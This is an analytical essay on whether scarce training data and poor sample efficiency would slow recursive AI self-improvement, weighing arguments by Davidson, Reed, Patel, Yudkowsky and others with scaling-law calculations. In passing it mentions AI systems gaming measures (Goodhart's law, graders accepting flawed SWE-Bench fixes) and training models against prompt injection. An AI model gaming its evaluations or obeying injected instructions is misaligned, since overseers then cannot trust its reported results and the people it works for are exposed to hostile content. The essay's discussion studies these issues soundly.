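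Byrnes and Bouchard agree that current methods lack something fundamental, but they differ over what to expect next. Byrnes concentrates on how fast events would move once someone discovers what is missing, and he guesses that this discovery will lead to human-level AI in "probably 5–25 years". Bouchard concentrates on the fact that nobody has discovered it yet. Both could be right about their main point if the discovery takes a long time and the change after it is sudden.

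We can't tell from the size of the gap in sample efficiency how long it will take to close. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes a related objection to Bostrom, who suggested that an AI might pass quickly from the level of a dull human to that of a brilliant one because the two are close together on the full scale of possible intelligence. A short distance on that scale could still take years of development to cross. Likewise, a very large gap in sample efficiency might close after one good idea or remain after decades of work.

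*New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) evaluates inferences like Bouchard's by considering how new the missing idea would have to be. It lists the main steps towards today's language models, including multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer design in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. Human-level AI could be far off if it needs a change as deep as the one in 2010, but it might be only a few years away if it needs one more step like those of 2022 or 2024. According to the essay, human-level AI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning, which would rule out the most radical kind of new start. So even if current AI is missing something, that is a weak reason to expect a long delay.

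### How far away the limits are

When Benthall posted his paper on a forum, the first objection was that he had shown only that self-improvement must stop somewhere. Most people who expected an intelligence explosion already accepted this. The important question is whether it would stop near human level.

A standard equation for growth towards a ceiling makes the difference clear:

dI/dt = rI(1 − I/K)

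Here I is intelligence, r is the initial growth rate without a ceiling, and K is the ceiling. Suppose human-level intelligence is 1. If K is 2, the ceiling has already halved growth at human level, and intelligence can at most double. If K is 1,000, growth is 99.9% of the unrestricted rate at human level and still 90% when intelligence reaches 100. A commenter who partly defended Benthall noted that mold in a fridge and a nuclear explosion both follow curves of this general shape, though they run out of fuel at very different scales.

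The same reply applies to Lawrence's argument that forecasting errors build up. Sotala cites a forecasting tournament in which the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. The best participants probably hadn't considered vastly more factors than the others. Forecasting has limits, but most people seem to be some way below them.

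Other commenters criticized Benthall's model of how an agent improves because it gave the prior infinite recalcitrance, meaning that the agent could never improve it. They argued that a system can learn better priors from experience or by optimizing itself "in a box".

An example from Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet helps to show why this matters. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to predict a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip this probability of being heads:

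(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives tails a probability of 1/6. For a coin with any fixed bias, after a few hundred flips the rule does almost as well as a predictor given the bias from the start. But suppose the sequence is HTT, repeated four times. That makes four heads and eight tails, so the rule gives heads a probability of 5/14, or about 36%. After 1,200 flips it gives 33%. A person can see that the next flip should be heads, but no amount of extra data will make the rule predict this.

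Suppose a designer changes the built-in assumptions. The new predictor initially gives a 50% chance to a coin with some fixed bias and a 50% chance to a repeating pattern of three flips, with all eight patterns equally likely. After the same twelve flips, it gives heads a probability of more than 99.9%. The designer could have compared the two predictors on old recordings of coin flips and kept the better one, without any new flips.

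Benthall could fairly answer that this still uses data. But that data has already been collected, so the improvement takes computing and thought, and no new observations. This is a good reply to the claim that choosing a better prior is impossible. It also weakens Premise 5, since a system could search for better learning methods in the same way. The search may still be hard, because the old data has to contain the kinds of patterns that matter in future problems, and there are far more possible assumptions than anyone could test.

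One of the critics also pointed out that Benthall's conclusion requires recalcitrance to rise at least in line with intelligence, not just to be high, and that Benthall had given little evidence of such a rise in the range that matters. The same critic conceded that strictly limiting access to data would probably slow an intelligence explosion, but thought an AI with internet access would have more data than it could process in any reasonable time. Internet access makes a general shortage of data less likely, though the internet may contain little of the particular data a system needs.

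### The reply to Chollet

Yudkowsky wrote that his MIRI reply to Chollet did not "try to carry the entire case for the intelligence explosion". He was assessing whether Chollet's arguments work, and Chollet's conclusion could be true even if they don't.

In one of these arguments, Chollet cited children who grow up without human company and never fully acquire language as evidence that intelligence depends on its surroundings. Yudkowsky replied that evolved traits tend to rely on anything the environment always provides. Human children nearly always grow up among other people, so natural selection didn't favor a brain that could manage without them. Their dependence therefore doesn't show how much experience an artificial learner would need. This also weakens Cegłowski's analogy between AI and animals with long childhoods, although it doesn't establish how long an AI's childhood would be.

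Yudkowsky also questioned Chollet's claim that human brains were never an important bottleneck in AI research. He imagined AI researchers thinking 1,000 times as fast, using ordinary computers and running no new physics or biology experiments. He thought other bottlenecks would waste most of the advantage, but research might still go 50 times as fast, fitting a year's work into about a week. He guessed that giving ordinary researchers computers 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress at most fivefold. Even a fivefold speedup would count as rapid here, since it would fit five years of progress into one.

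These numbers are guesses. The thought experiment also starts with researchers who are already competent, so it answers Chollet's point about bottlenecks but not Premise 4, the claim that a data-hungry system can't become a competent researcher.

Yudkowsky argued more convincingly that bottlenecks don't always prevent exponential growth, citing the growth of the world economy as people found ways around them. However, he broadly agreed with Chollet that recent scientific progress had been roughly linear. He blamed badly run human institutions and didn't expect a single, unified AI to have the same problem, but he offered no measurements to distinguish that explanation from the simpler one that discoveries get harder.

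*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, by an engineer with a background in neuroscience and deep learning, concludes that a very fast takeoff is "possible but unlikely". It argues that most of the valid technical arguments on either side depend on efficiency, meaning how much a new design could improve on existing brains and computers.

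## The case that scarce data slows self-improvement

By 2026, the dispute had largely moved from whether a shortage of data would prevent rapid self-improvement to how much the shortage would slow it. Much of the dispute concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI systems keep improving the software, without any growth in computing hardware. Such an explosion wouldn't have to wait for new chip factories, but it would take place mostly inside data centers, where AI systems would have only the data their company already owned or could produce.

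*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes the two sides. One expects AI to start transforming the world within months of taking over its own research. The other thinks the necessary breakthroughs will take perhaps five years, perhaps 20 or more.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, told Transformer that the need for data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion, because an AI has to learn how to do research before it can speed research up. Research takes many skills, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects, running enormous computing clusters, and having the "taste" to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. People learn these skills on the job, and much of what they learn isn't written down. Other knowledge doesn't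 exist yet, because nobody has run the relevant studies.

Reed thinks there may be almost no examples of some skills, which would slow even a learner as efficient as a person. Cutting the number of examples a machine needs from a million to 100 doesn't help if it has none. Reed's claim is stronger than Premise 4, which concerns only data-hungry learners.

A company could try to produce the missing data. Reed imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, wearing a camera, narrating their work and answering the AI's questions. He suspects that recording enough data to begin would take months, that the first attempt at training would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. Delays like these could add several years to a takeoff.

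Chipmaking is a poor test of the fastest scenario, however, because a software intelligence explosion needs no new chips. Research taste is a better example, since an automated researcher would need it and few people have written down how they use it. But the people who have it already work at AI companies, which can record and question them more easily than they could a chipmaker's staff.

Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds reinforcement-learning environments for AI companies, describes a similar shortage. Each environment consists of a simulated setting, tasks for a model to attempt and a way to score the results. One project trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. To write the tasks, the company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and McIntyre told Transformer that there are "only so many top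 red teamers in the world that you can hire". The company can't simply record experts at work instead, because the recordings are too unstructured for current training methods. He warned that rushing the work would "just produce slop", though he thought the limits could eventually change.

How much this slows progress depends on who builds the environments. Suppose a model has 10,000 weaknesses, and an engineer needs a week to build an environment that corrects one of them. Two hundred engineers could correct them all in 50 weeks. If an AI system could build each environment in an hour, 200 copies of it would need 50 hours. But if only a few dozen people in the world could judge whether the results were any good, progress would still be limited by how fast those people could work.

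Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, and cites guesses that they also use about 20% of their computing to generate data. *A Stargate for Data*, a newsletter post by willdepue, forecasts that spending on data will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030, and calls tacit knowledge and undocumented processes the "dark matter of the internet". Companies can pay more experts to work at once, but money helps less when they have to finish one study before they can design the next.

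### Practice that a data center can't supply

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepted that AI systems were starting to build themselves, but denied that automating AI research would quickly produce superintelligence in every other field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expected an isolated AI to improve its test scores without getting much better at the real tasks.

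Reed argued that AI systems get good at what they have the chance to practice. The internet contains plenty of writing about most jobs but few records of people doing them. Training a model to negotiate by giving it articles about negotiation is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because code on the internet is the work itself. To show how much this matters, Reed asked how AI coding would have developed if the internet had never existed. He guessed that companies would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labor to make up for the missing data, and thought most other tasks were in the same position as coding without the internet.

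If an AI simulated the practice instead, Reed doubted that it could tell whether the simulation was right. He pointed to SWE-Bench, a test built from real programming problems, where human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. An AI can guess whether customers will buy a new product, but nobody knows until it goes on sale. Reed compared this to the economist Friedrich Hayek's view that markets reveal preferences and knowledge that no central planner could collect.

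Reed had a related doubt about continual learning, the ability to keep picking up new skills while working. An AI with this ability might be deployed knowing little about most jobs and then learn them quickly. But its designers would have to compare learning methods, and he didn't see how they could do that without a varied set of real problems.

Even if all of this is correct, it mostly limits what happens after AI research speeds up. An AI company has a supply of real AI research problems and can measure whether a change to its models worked. Reed noted that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for coding. An AI could therefore do several years of AI research in one while still being very bad at running a restaurant, and this would count as rapid self-improvement. Reed's claim to Transformer that a shortage of data will slow AI research itself is a stronger objection to rapid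 self-improvement, because it applies to the speedup and not just to its effects.

### Hundreds of experts for each skill

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, gave the most detailed account of how many demonstrations current systems need. Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. In 1,000 attempts, a model that solves a task once in 100 tries will produce about ten successes to learn from, while one that solves it once in a million tries will almost certainly produce none. Companies therefore train the model on human demonstrations first, to raise its success rate to a useful level.

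Patel thought this required "mind-stretching amounts" of expert work in every field. Data suppliers were advertising for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. He estimated that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts to write examples and scoring guides and explain their reasoning. The model may then attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

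This is good evidence for something like Premise 2, at least with 2026 methods. If learning one kind of office work made the next kind easy, companies wouldn't need to hire so many specialists. The cost may not matter much for common jobs, since a company can spread it over billions of uses of the same model.

Patel saw that the speed of self-improvement depended on whether AI systems that learn much less efficiently than people could still solve the remaining research problems, including their own inefficiency. He left the question open in June, but by November he had concluded that such systems probably could.

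### Three kinds of shortage

Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organization Forethought, set out the weaker case that scarce data would slow self-improvement without stopping it in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He distinguished shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. For example, a company training an AI to build financial models in spreadsheets might have 1,000 finished ones. It is short of quantity if it needs 10,000 more of the same standard, of quality if it needs spreadsheets by better analysts, and of coverage if it needs recordings of analysts at work, because a finished spreadsheet doesn't show how the analyst built it.

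Davidson also divided future progress into three phases. In the first, companies keep scaling up their systems until AI matches human AI researchers. The second is a software intelligence explosion, and in the third, AI spreads through the rest of the economy. The table summarizes what he expects in each phase.

| Phase | Main shortages | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Quantity and quality of pretraining data; coverage of research tasks | Possibly a significant delay |
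| Software intelligence explosion | Coverage of newly invented techniques; quality beyond expert level | A slowdown, probably to less than twice the original length |
| Spread through the economy | Coverage of most jobs | Most work in competitive industries automated within about a year |

### Learning algorithms and trained networks

The forecast for the last phase appears to conflict with Patel's account of hundreds of experts for every skill. Davidson answers that AI researchers would invent a much more sample-efficient learning algorithm during the explosion, and companies would use it instead of today's methods to teach thousands of jobs.

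A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns experience into a trained network. Davidson argues that learning algorithms transfer between fields far better than the networks they produce. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm to master both. The transformer design first worked on text and later on images, audio and robot control. Human learning evolved among people who hunted on the savanna, but it also lets people learn string theory.

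If this is right, Premise 2 could be true of every trained network yet only a temporary obstacle. Each job might need its own examples, but a better algorithm could reduce the number needed in every field at once. Davidson thinks AI will probably match or beat human sample efficiency by the end of the explosion. The ways he suggests include better training from scratch, better learning from examples in the prompt, AI-generated training data, and entirely new approaches.

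The historical examples show that an algorithm can work in many fields, but not that it can learn from few examples in each, as Davidson's argument requires. AlphaZero learned both Go and chess because a computer can simulate the games perfectly and supply unlimited practice, so it didn't have to learn Go from a hundred games. An algorithm that needs few examples to learn well-defined digital tasks might need far more when the feedback is slow or misleading.

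Davidson proposes that AI researchers develop a learning algorithm on one set of digital tasks, such as mathematics and coding, then test it on very different ones, such as an online game, specialist accounting software or a government computer system. They could also include a few physical tasks, and would keep only the algorithms that transferred well. Evolution never selected human learning for its usefulness in modern jobs, so a company that measures transfer directly should have an advantage. This answers much of Reed's worry about having too few problems to test learning methods on, though it doesn't provide data on how voters or customers react.

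AI would still need some real-world data for each job. Davidson calculates that 1,000 people could produce over 300 years' worth of experience in four months if they recorded their screens and wore cameras. Many companies would refuse to share this data because it may protect them from competitors. He expects AI companies to offer exclusive deals, in which the trained AI works only for the business that supplied the data. He admits that these deals might fail because of distrust, employees' resistance or legal barriers.

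All of this assumes that the explosion has already produced the new algorithm. A sceptic could accept that the algorithm would solve the problem and still doubt that data-hungry systems can develop it.

### Techniques without a textbook

For that reason, the most important part of Davidson's analysis concerns the early explosion, when AI has matched human researchers but still learns inefficiently. He defines this stage as the point when an AI company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. The AI systems would be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than the researchers, but would need far more data to learn something new.

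Today's models can work with the transformer because they trained on a vast number of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it; the original paper alone would not have been enough. No such material exists for a technique that an AI invented last week. The AI might therefore match human researchers on established methods but do worse than them on its own inventions. Davidson calls this disadvantage a "paradigm tax".

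To train its next version on each discovery, the AI would have to produce a large and varied collection of material that shows the technique in use, because a data-hungry learner needs more than a few papers. That takes time and computing power, and models often learn less from AI-written material than from human writing. A company could avoid this work by sticking to familiar techniques, but it would then miss some of the best improvements.

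Here Premise 1 directly affects the pace of self-improvement, which it rarely did in the 2010s version of the argument. The better an AI gets at changing its field, the faster its training data goes out of date. Yet people also struggle with new techniques because they have little experience with them, and thousands of copies of an AI could practice a new technique at the same time. Once AI learns as efficiently as people, a short write-up would be enough to teach it a new technique and the slowdown would disappear, though Davidson doesn't expect AI to learn that efficiently until late in the intelligence explosion.

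A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that the tax might make an accelerating explosion difficult or impossible until AI reached roughly human sample efficiency. Good research taste has to keep up as a field changes, so learning it from few examples may be essential. Davidson thinks human researchers would keep doing the work for which there is little data. Without them, AI systems could make up for poor judgment with constant testing and a lot of thinking time. Davidson's analysis doesn't settle whether they could do so efficiently enough, which is a central question in the dispute.

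### Data better than any expert's

The other slowdown Davidson expects concerns data quality. Companies have improved their training data by filtering out bad web pages and, increasingly, by hiring experts. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for its systems to learn from. These methods collect skill that people already have, so once an AI is better than the experts, it has nobody better to copy.

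An AI can still produce better data for itself. It might spend hours on a problem it normally answers in a minute, then train on the improved answer. It can also practice on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Human experts already build environments with tasks they couldn't complete themselves but can grade, so expert skill isn't an absolute limit. But Davidson argues that creating superhuman data from scratch will usually be harder than collecting good human data.

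Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often extend past trends in software progress, but Epoch AI, a research group, suggests that most of that progress may have come from better data. A Dwarkesh Podcast study by Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better model designs did. The experiments were small, so they may have underestimated model changes that help mainly at large scale. But if better data accounts for most of the past trend, and improving data becomes harder beyond expert level, then forecasts that extend the trend are too fast.

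Davidson notes that data in some fields is already close to expert quality. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the ceiling may not matter much, and the correction may be small.

He is less worried about the quantity of data. Software progress means getting the same ability from less computing and less data, so it doesn't require an ever-larger dataset. Researchers can also test a thousand training methods on the same data.

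### Whether an equal handicap leaves acceleration intact

Davidson argues that these obstacles would slow an explosion without stopping it from accelerating. In Forethought's example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. With a data bottleneck, each step might take 50% longer (six months and one and a half months), but the second would still be four times as fast as the first.

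The same reasoning works for a longer series. Suppose the first major improvement takes 12 months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The steps take 12, 9, 6.75 months and so on, and their total approaches:

12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months

If data problems make every step take 50% longer, the first three take 18, 13.5 and about 10.1 months, and the total for all steps approaches 72 months. Each step still takes three-quarters as long as the previous one, so progress accelerates as before.

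Now suppose the handicap grows by a third with each step, multiplying the first step's time by 1.5, the second's by 2 and the third's by about 2.67. Each step then takes 18 months (12 × 1.5, 9 × 2 and 6.75 × 2.67), so progress no longer accelerates. If the handicap grew faster, each step would take longer than the last.

A handicap could also be a fixed delay, such as six months to collect new data before each improvement. The table compares all these cases in months per step.

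| Step | No handicap | Half as long again | Handicap grows by a third | Fixed six-month wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 9 | 13.5 | 18 | 15 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 10.1 | 18 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 18 | 6.9 |
| Total for ten steps | 45 | 68 | 180 | 105 |

The three kinds of handicap look identical at the first step, so we might not be able to tell early in an explosion which one applied. If the handicap is a fixed wait, the steps keep getting shorter, but there can never be more than two a year.

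Davidson's conclusion therefore follows if the handicap lengthens each step by roughly the same factor. He argues that it would, because there is no human data for steps beyond expert level and no textbook for a new paradigm. That is plausible, but he has no measurements to support it. The handicap could grow if AI systems became worse at checking their own work as it moved further beyond human understanding. Collecting Reed's camera recordings would add something closer to a fixed delay, because smarter software can't speed up the working days being recorded. The slowdown from new paradigms, on the other hand, should shrink as sample efficiency improves.

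Davidson also describes a model in which data limits make an explosion accelerate more than expected. If improving data gets gradually harder as it approaches expert quality, past progress already reflects that growing difficulty. Once AI passes that level, the difficulty stops growing, and progress speeds up relative to the old trend. He thinks a sudden change at that level is more likely than a gradual one, because collecting human skill is so different from creating new data.

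Overall, he would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, though this is a judgment rather than the output of a model. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode from November, reports that he still thought data wouldn't stop an explosion.

Even a twofold slowdown could matter in a borderline case. If AI would otherwise make three years of progress in one year, the slowdown would cut that to a year and a half, which isn't rapid. Progress would still be rapid if the slowdown cut it from ten years' worth to five.

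### Reaching the explosion

Davidson's largest concession is that data shortages might significantly delay the first phase, the automation of AI research. Models have plenty of code to learn from, but much less data that demonstrates research taste. If training on one research task does little to help models with others, companies may have to record researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of the job. The length of the delay depends on how well reinforcement learning generalizes as companies scale it up, and how hard specialized data is to collect.

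Davidson and Reed both think missing data could hold up the automation of research. Reed expects one delay to lead to another, but Davidson expects the problem to ease once AI can do most of the work, because an AI company can watch its systems fail at real research and immediately design better examples, tests and environments.

Patel has moved towards Davidson's view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he forecast superintelligence by 2030, having previously expected it to take most of a decade. AI's success on well-defined mathematical problems had persuaded him that it would soon have similar success in AI research, where researchers can test many ideas by experiment without a deep theory of why they work.

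In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied to some listeners who objected that he was ignoring data. He argued that pretraining data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter it and generate more. They didn't need expertise in any other field, so an AI that matched them could continue the work. This is a good answer for pretraining data, but it is less convincing for the demonstrations he described in June, which companies had to get from lawyers, consultants and other specialists.

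Another objection was that a measure of progress is useful only if the AI can't game it, and that devising such measures is most of the work. Patel replied that AI research has many such measures. For instance, researchers can measure a model's loss on text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. If a method improves all of them at once, the gains are less likely to come from a flaw in one measure.

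Recent figures from OpenAI suggest that data limits hadn't stopped pretraining progress from speeding up by late 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on unseen material from the company's own codebase. The average loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Davidson had written in September that limits on the quantity and quality of data were already somewhat reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. The acceleration is consistent with this, since the loss might have fallen even faster with more good data. But code is one of the subjects with the most training data, so the acceleration is weak evidence about research taste, for which Davidson expects examples to be much scarcer.

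## How many more examples machines need than people

Premise 1, that a learning system needs far more examples than a person to acquire a skill, is the easiest of the five to test, because we can count what each learner takes in. In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel did this for language. He assumed that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly 200 million words by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Taking 10 trillion and 100 trillion as examples:

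10 trillion / 200 million = 50,000

100 trillion / 200 million = 500,000

Patel called the difference "close to a million fold", which would take 200 trillion tokens, so he was rounding up. Some companies publish their totals. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion, which are 75,000 and 180,000 times the human figure. (A token is usually a little shorter than a word, so all these ratios are slightly too high.)

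But these ratios compare how much data two learners consumed, not how much they needed to reach the same skill. A frontier model can discuss tax law and organic chemistry in dozens of languages, which an average adult can't do. Small models trained on about as many words as a child hears allow a fairer comparison. According to *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input*, the best of them come close to human competence in grammar.

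Language models do much worse at using language than at grammar. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* discusses the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, which entrants could reuse as often as they liked. Even the most impressive entries couldn't understand and produce simple questions, which children can do by age two, after hearing about 10 million tokens of language. The gap may therefore be small for grammar and still large for conversation.

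### Evolution and the senses

One objection to Patel's comparison is that evolution did most of a person's training in advance. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results. It has about 3 billion letters, each of which stores two bits because there are four possible letters. That comes to 750 megabytes, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. Patel thinks that evolution found good settings and goals for the brain's learning, but that the learning happens within a lifetime.

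This shows that people aren't born with anything like a trained network, but evolution may still have helped a lot, because a short specification can save a lot of data. In the earlier coin example, one built-in assumption did what no number of flips could, and 750 megabytes can hold a great many such assumptions. But people benefit from them either way, so this objection explains Premise 1 more than it refutes it.

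Another objection is that children learn from sights, sounds and touch as well as words. Patel estimates that all this adds up to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If a person takes in 100 billion tokens and a model trains on 10 trillion, the model uses 100 times as many. The ratio rises to 10,000 if the person takes in 10 billion and the model trains on 100 trillion.

The answer depends heavily on how we convert sights into tokens. An eye sends the brain roughly 10 million bits a second, or almost 4 quadrillion bits over 18 years of waking life. A frontier model's 40 trillion tokens, at 16 bits each, come to 0.64 quadrillion bits. By this count, an 18-year-old has received about six times as much data as the model. But most of that data is very repetitive, since someone who spends an hour in one room mostly sees the same furniture.

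People born blind receive none of this visual data, and Patel points out that they are just as intelligent as everyone else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading may take in far fewer than 200 million words. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through touch, and graduated from college. These cases make it unlikely that people learn quickly because of the volume of data from their eyes and ears. They don't show that experience is unimportant, because blind and deaf people still learn through touch, movement and contact with other people.

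### Taking away what people already know

Prior knowledge is a more serious objection. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, using several versions of a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a monster, picks up a key and opens a door. They told players only the controls, and 120 people tried each version. People took an average of 1.8 minutes to finish the original version.

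The researchers then changed how the game looked without changing how it worked. Replacing the objects and ladders with plain colored blocks raised the average time to 4.3 minutes. Adding decoy blocks, so that players couldn't tell where the real objects were, raised it to 7.7 minutes. When all these familiar visual cues were hidden, people needed 20 minutes and died about 40 times, compared with 3.3 times in the original. Many quit, and many said they could solve the game only by memorizing it.

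In a smaller game, Dubey and colleagues compared people with a reinforcement-learning program. People finished after about 3,000 inputs, or 6,500 when the researchers disguised the objects. The program needed about 4 million in both cases, because it started with no knowledge of ladders or monsters that a disguise could make useless. It therefore needed about 1,300 times as many inputs as people in the original game, and about 600 times as many in the disguised version.

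The larger game was too hard for the program, so there is no direct measurement of the gap with every cue hidden. If people slowed down as much in the smaller game as they did in the larger one, they would need about 33,000 inputs, and the program would still need 120 times as many. People would still know that things fall and that the left arrow key moves the character left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could hardly finish the game themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

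So prior knowledge explains much, perhaps most, of the gap in this game. The comparison also uses an algorithm from 2017.

Prior knowledge is a weaker explanation for why models need so many examples after pretraining, when they know more facts than any student. Patel notes that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, yet companies hire hundreds of experts to teach a model one office skill. But this comparison applies only to training. A model can also learn some tasks from a few examples in its prompt.

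### What a larger network would save

Another possible explanation is that models are smaller than the brain. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, or synapses, and Patel guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion weights. Larger models generally need less data to reach a given loss, so a network as large as the brain might learn as efficiently as the brain does.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, provide a way to estimate the effect. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted this formula to the results:

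L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from limited training data. Researchers call this the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fitted values as α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28, so each doubling of the data reduces the last term by about 18%.

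To find out how much data an infinitely large model would save, start with a company that gets the lowest loss it can from a fixed amount of computing. The computing needed is proportional to N × D, so if the company makes the model 1% larger, it has to use about 1% less data. The size term then falls by α percent of itself, and the data term rises by β percent of itself. At the best balance, these changes cancel out:

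α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term. It can reach the same loss with a smaller amount of data, D′, at which its data term alone equals the old total:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Solving this for the saving gives:

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β) = (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

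Patel rounds this to 10. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits both exponents at about 0.353, which gives a sevenfold saving in data. For a 50,000-fold saving, two equal exponents would have to be about 0.064, less than a fifth of that value. A model of realistic size would save even less. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, going from 5 trillion weights to 100 trillion would reduce the data needed by a factor of only 4.5.

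However, frontier companies don't aim for the best balance. They train smaller models on more data, because small models are cheaper to run. In their Dwarkesh Podcast study, Patel and Han report that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained, meaning that they get up to 100 times as many tokens per weight as the scaling law recommends. If a model is k times too small for its data, its size term is k^α times larger, and the saving becomes:

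(1 + (β/α) × k^α)^(1/β)

| Times overtrained (k) | Data saved by infinite size | Left of a 50,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 times | 5,900 |
| 10 | 40 times | 1,300 |
| 100 | 300 times | 170 |

Part of the gap in Patel's comparison therefore comes from a business decision. Even so, in every row of the table, a model of unlimited size would need at least 100 times as much text as a person.

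The calculation assumes that the formula holds far outside the range of the experiments. A person's 200 million words is one twenty-fifth of the smallest dataset Hoffmann and colleagues used, and the calculation also assumes an infinitely large model. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) that the published constants fit the original data poorly, partly because of rounding. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as the amount of computing rises further above the range used to fit it. The formula also treats model size and data as separate terms, and *Skaling* (2026) gets a better fit by letting them interact.

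These problems make 8.5 a rough figure, but it would have to be off by a factor of thousands for size alone to close a 50,000-fold gap. More importantly, the formula describes one family of networks, trained in one way with a single pass through the text, so it can't be used to predict how efficient a different training method would be.

### Paying with computation instead of data

The simplest change is to train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on a dataset up to about four times works almost as well as training on that much new text. Companies had little reason to go further while there was plenty of new text, so neural networks could learn more efficiently than they do with current training methods.

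In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a model could do with limited text and unlimited computing. They used 200 million tokens, which happens to match Patel's estimate for a person. With standard methods, too many passes through the text made the models worse, because they began to memorize it instead of learning general patterns. Making the models larger eventually hurt too, contrary to the Chinchilla formula. A model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

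Kim and colleagues fixed this by greatly increasing weight decay, and larger models again did better. Weight decay shrinks the weights during training, which discourages memorizing. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that with unlimited computing power, the two methods together would need 5.17 times less data than the standard one. In a test on mathematical text, a group of models trained on 4 billion tokens did better than a model trained in the usual way on 73 billion.

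Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports a tenfold saving in training data from a similar approach. Ten models trained on the same 100 million tokens jointly matched an ordinary model trained on a billion. Such savings are useful to a company running out of text, but they are small compared with a factor of 50,000.

Reinforcement learning has had larger gains. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a program on 26 Atari games, with only about two hours of play to learn each one. The program learns to predict what will happen in a game and searches through simulated moves before it acts. It also goes back over old experiences with its latest model, so it can learn from the same moment more than once.

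Wang and colleagues scored each game so that random play counts as 0 and the human reference score as 1. The program's average was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. It beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games, but its results were very uneven. In Asterix it scored 61,810, compared with 8,503 for the human. In Private Eye, where the player must explore a lot before earning any points, it scored about 100, compared with almost 70,000 for the human. A few very high scores raise the average a lot, so the median is the better guide.

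Imagined practice can even replace playing the real game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a program called Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft, a game about exploring, gathering materials and building things. The program learned to predict the next frame of video from the player's actions, then practiced inside its own predictions, without playing the real game until the final test.

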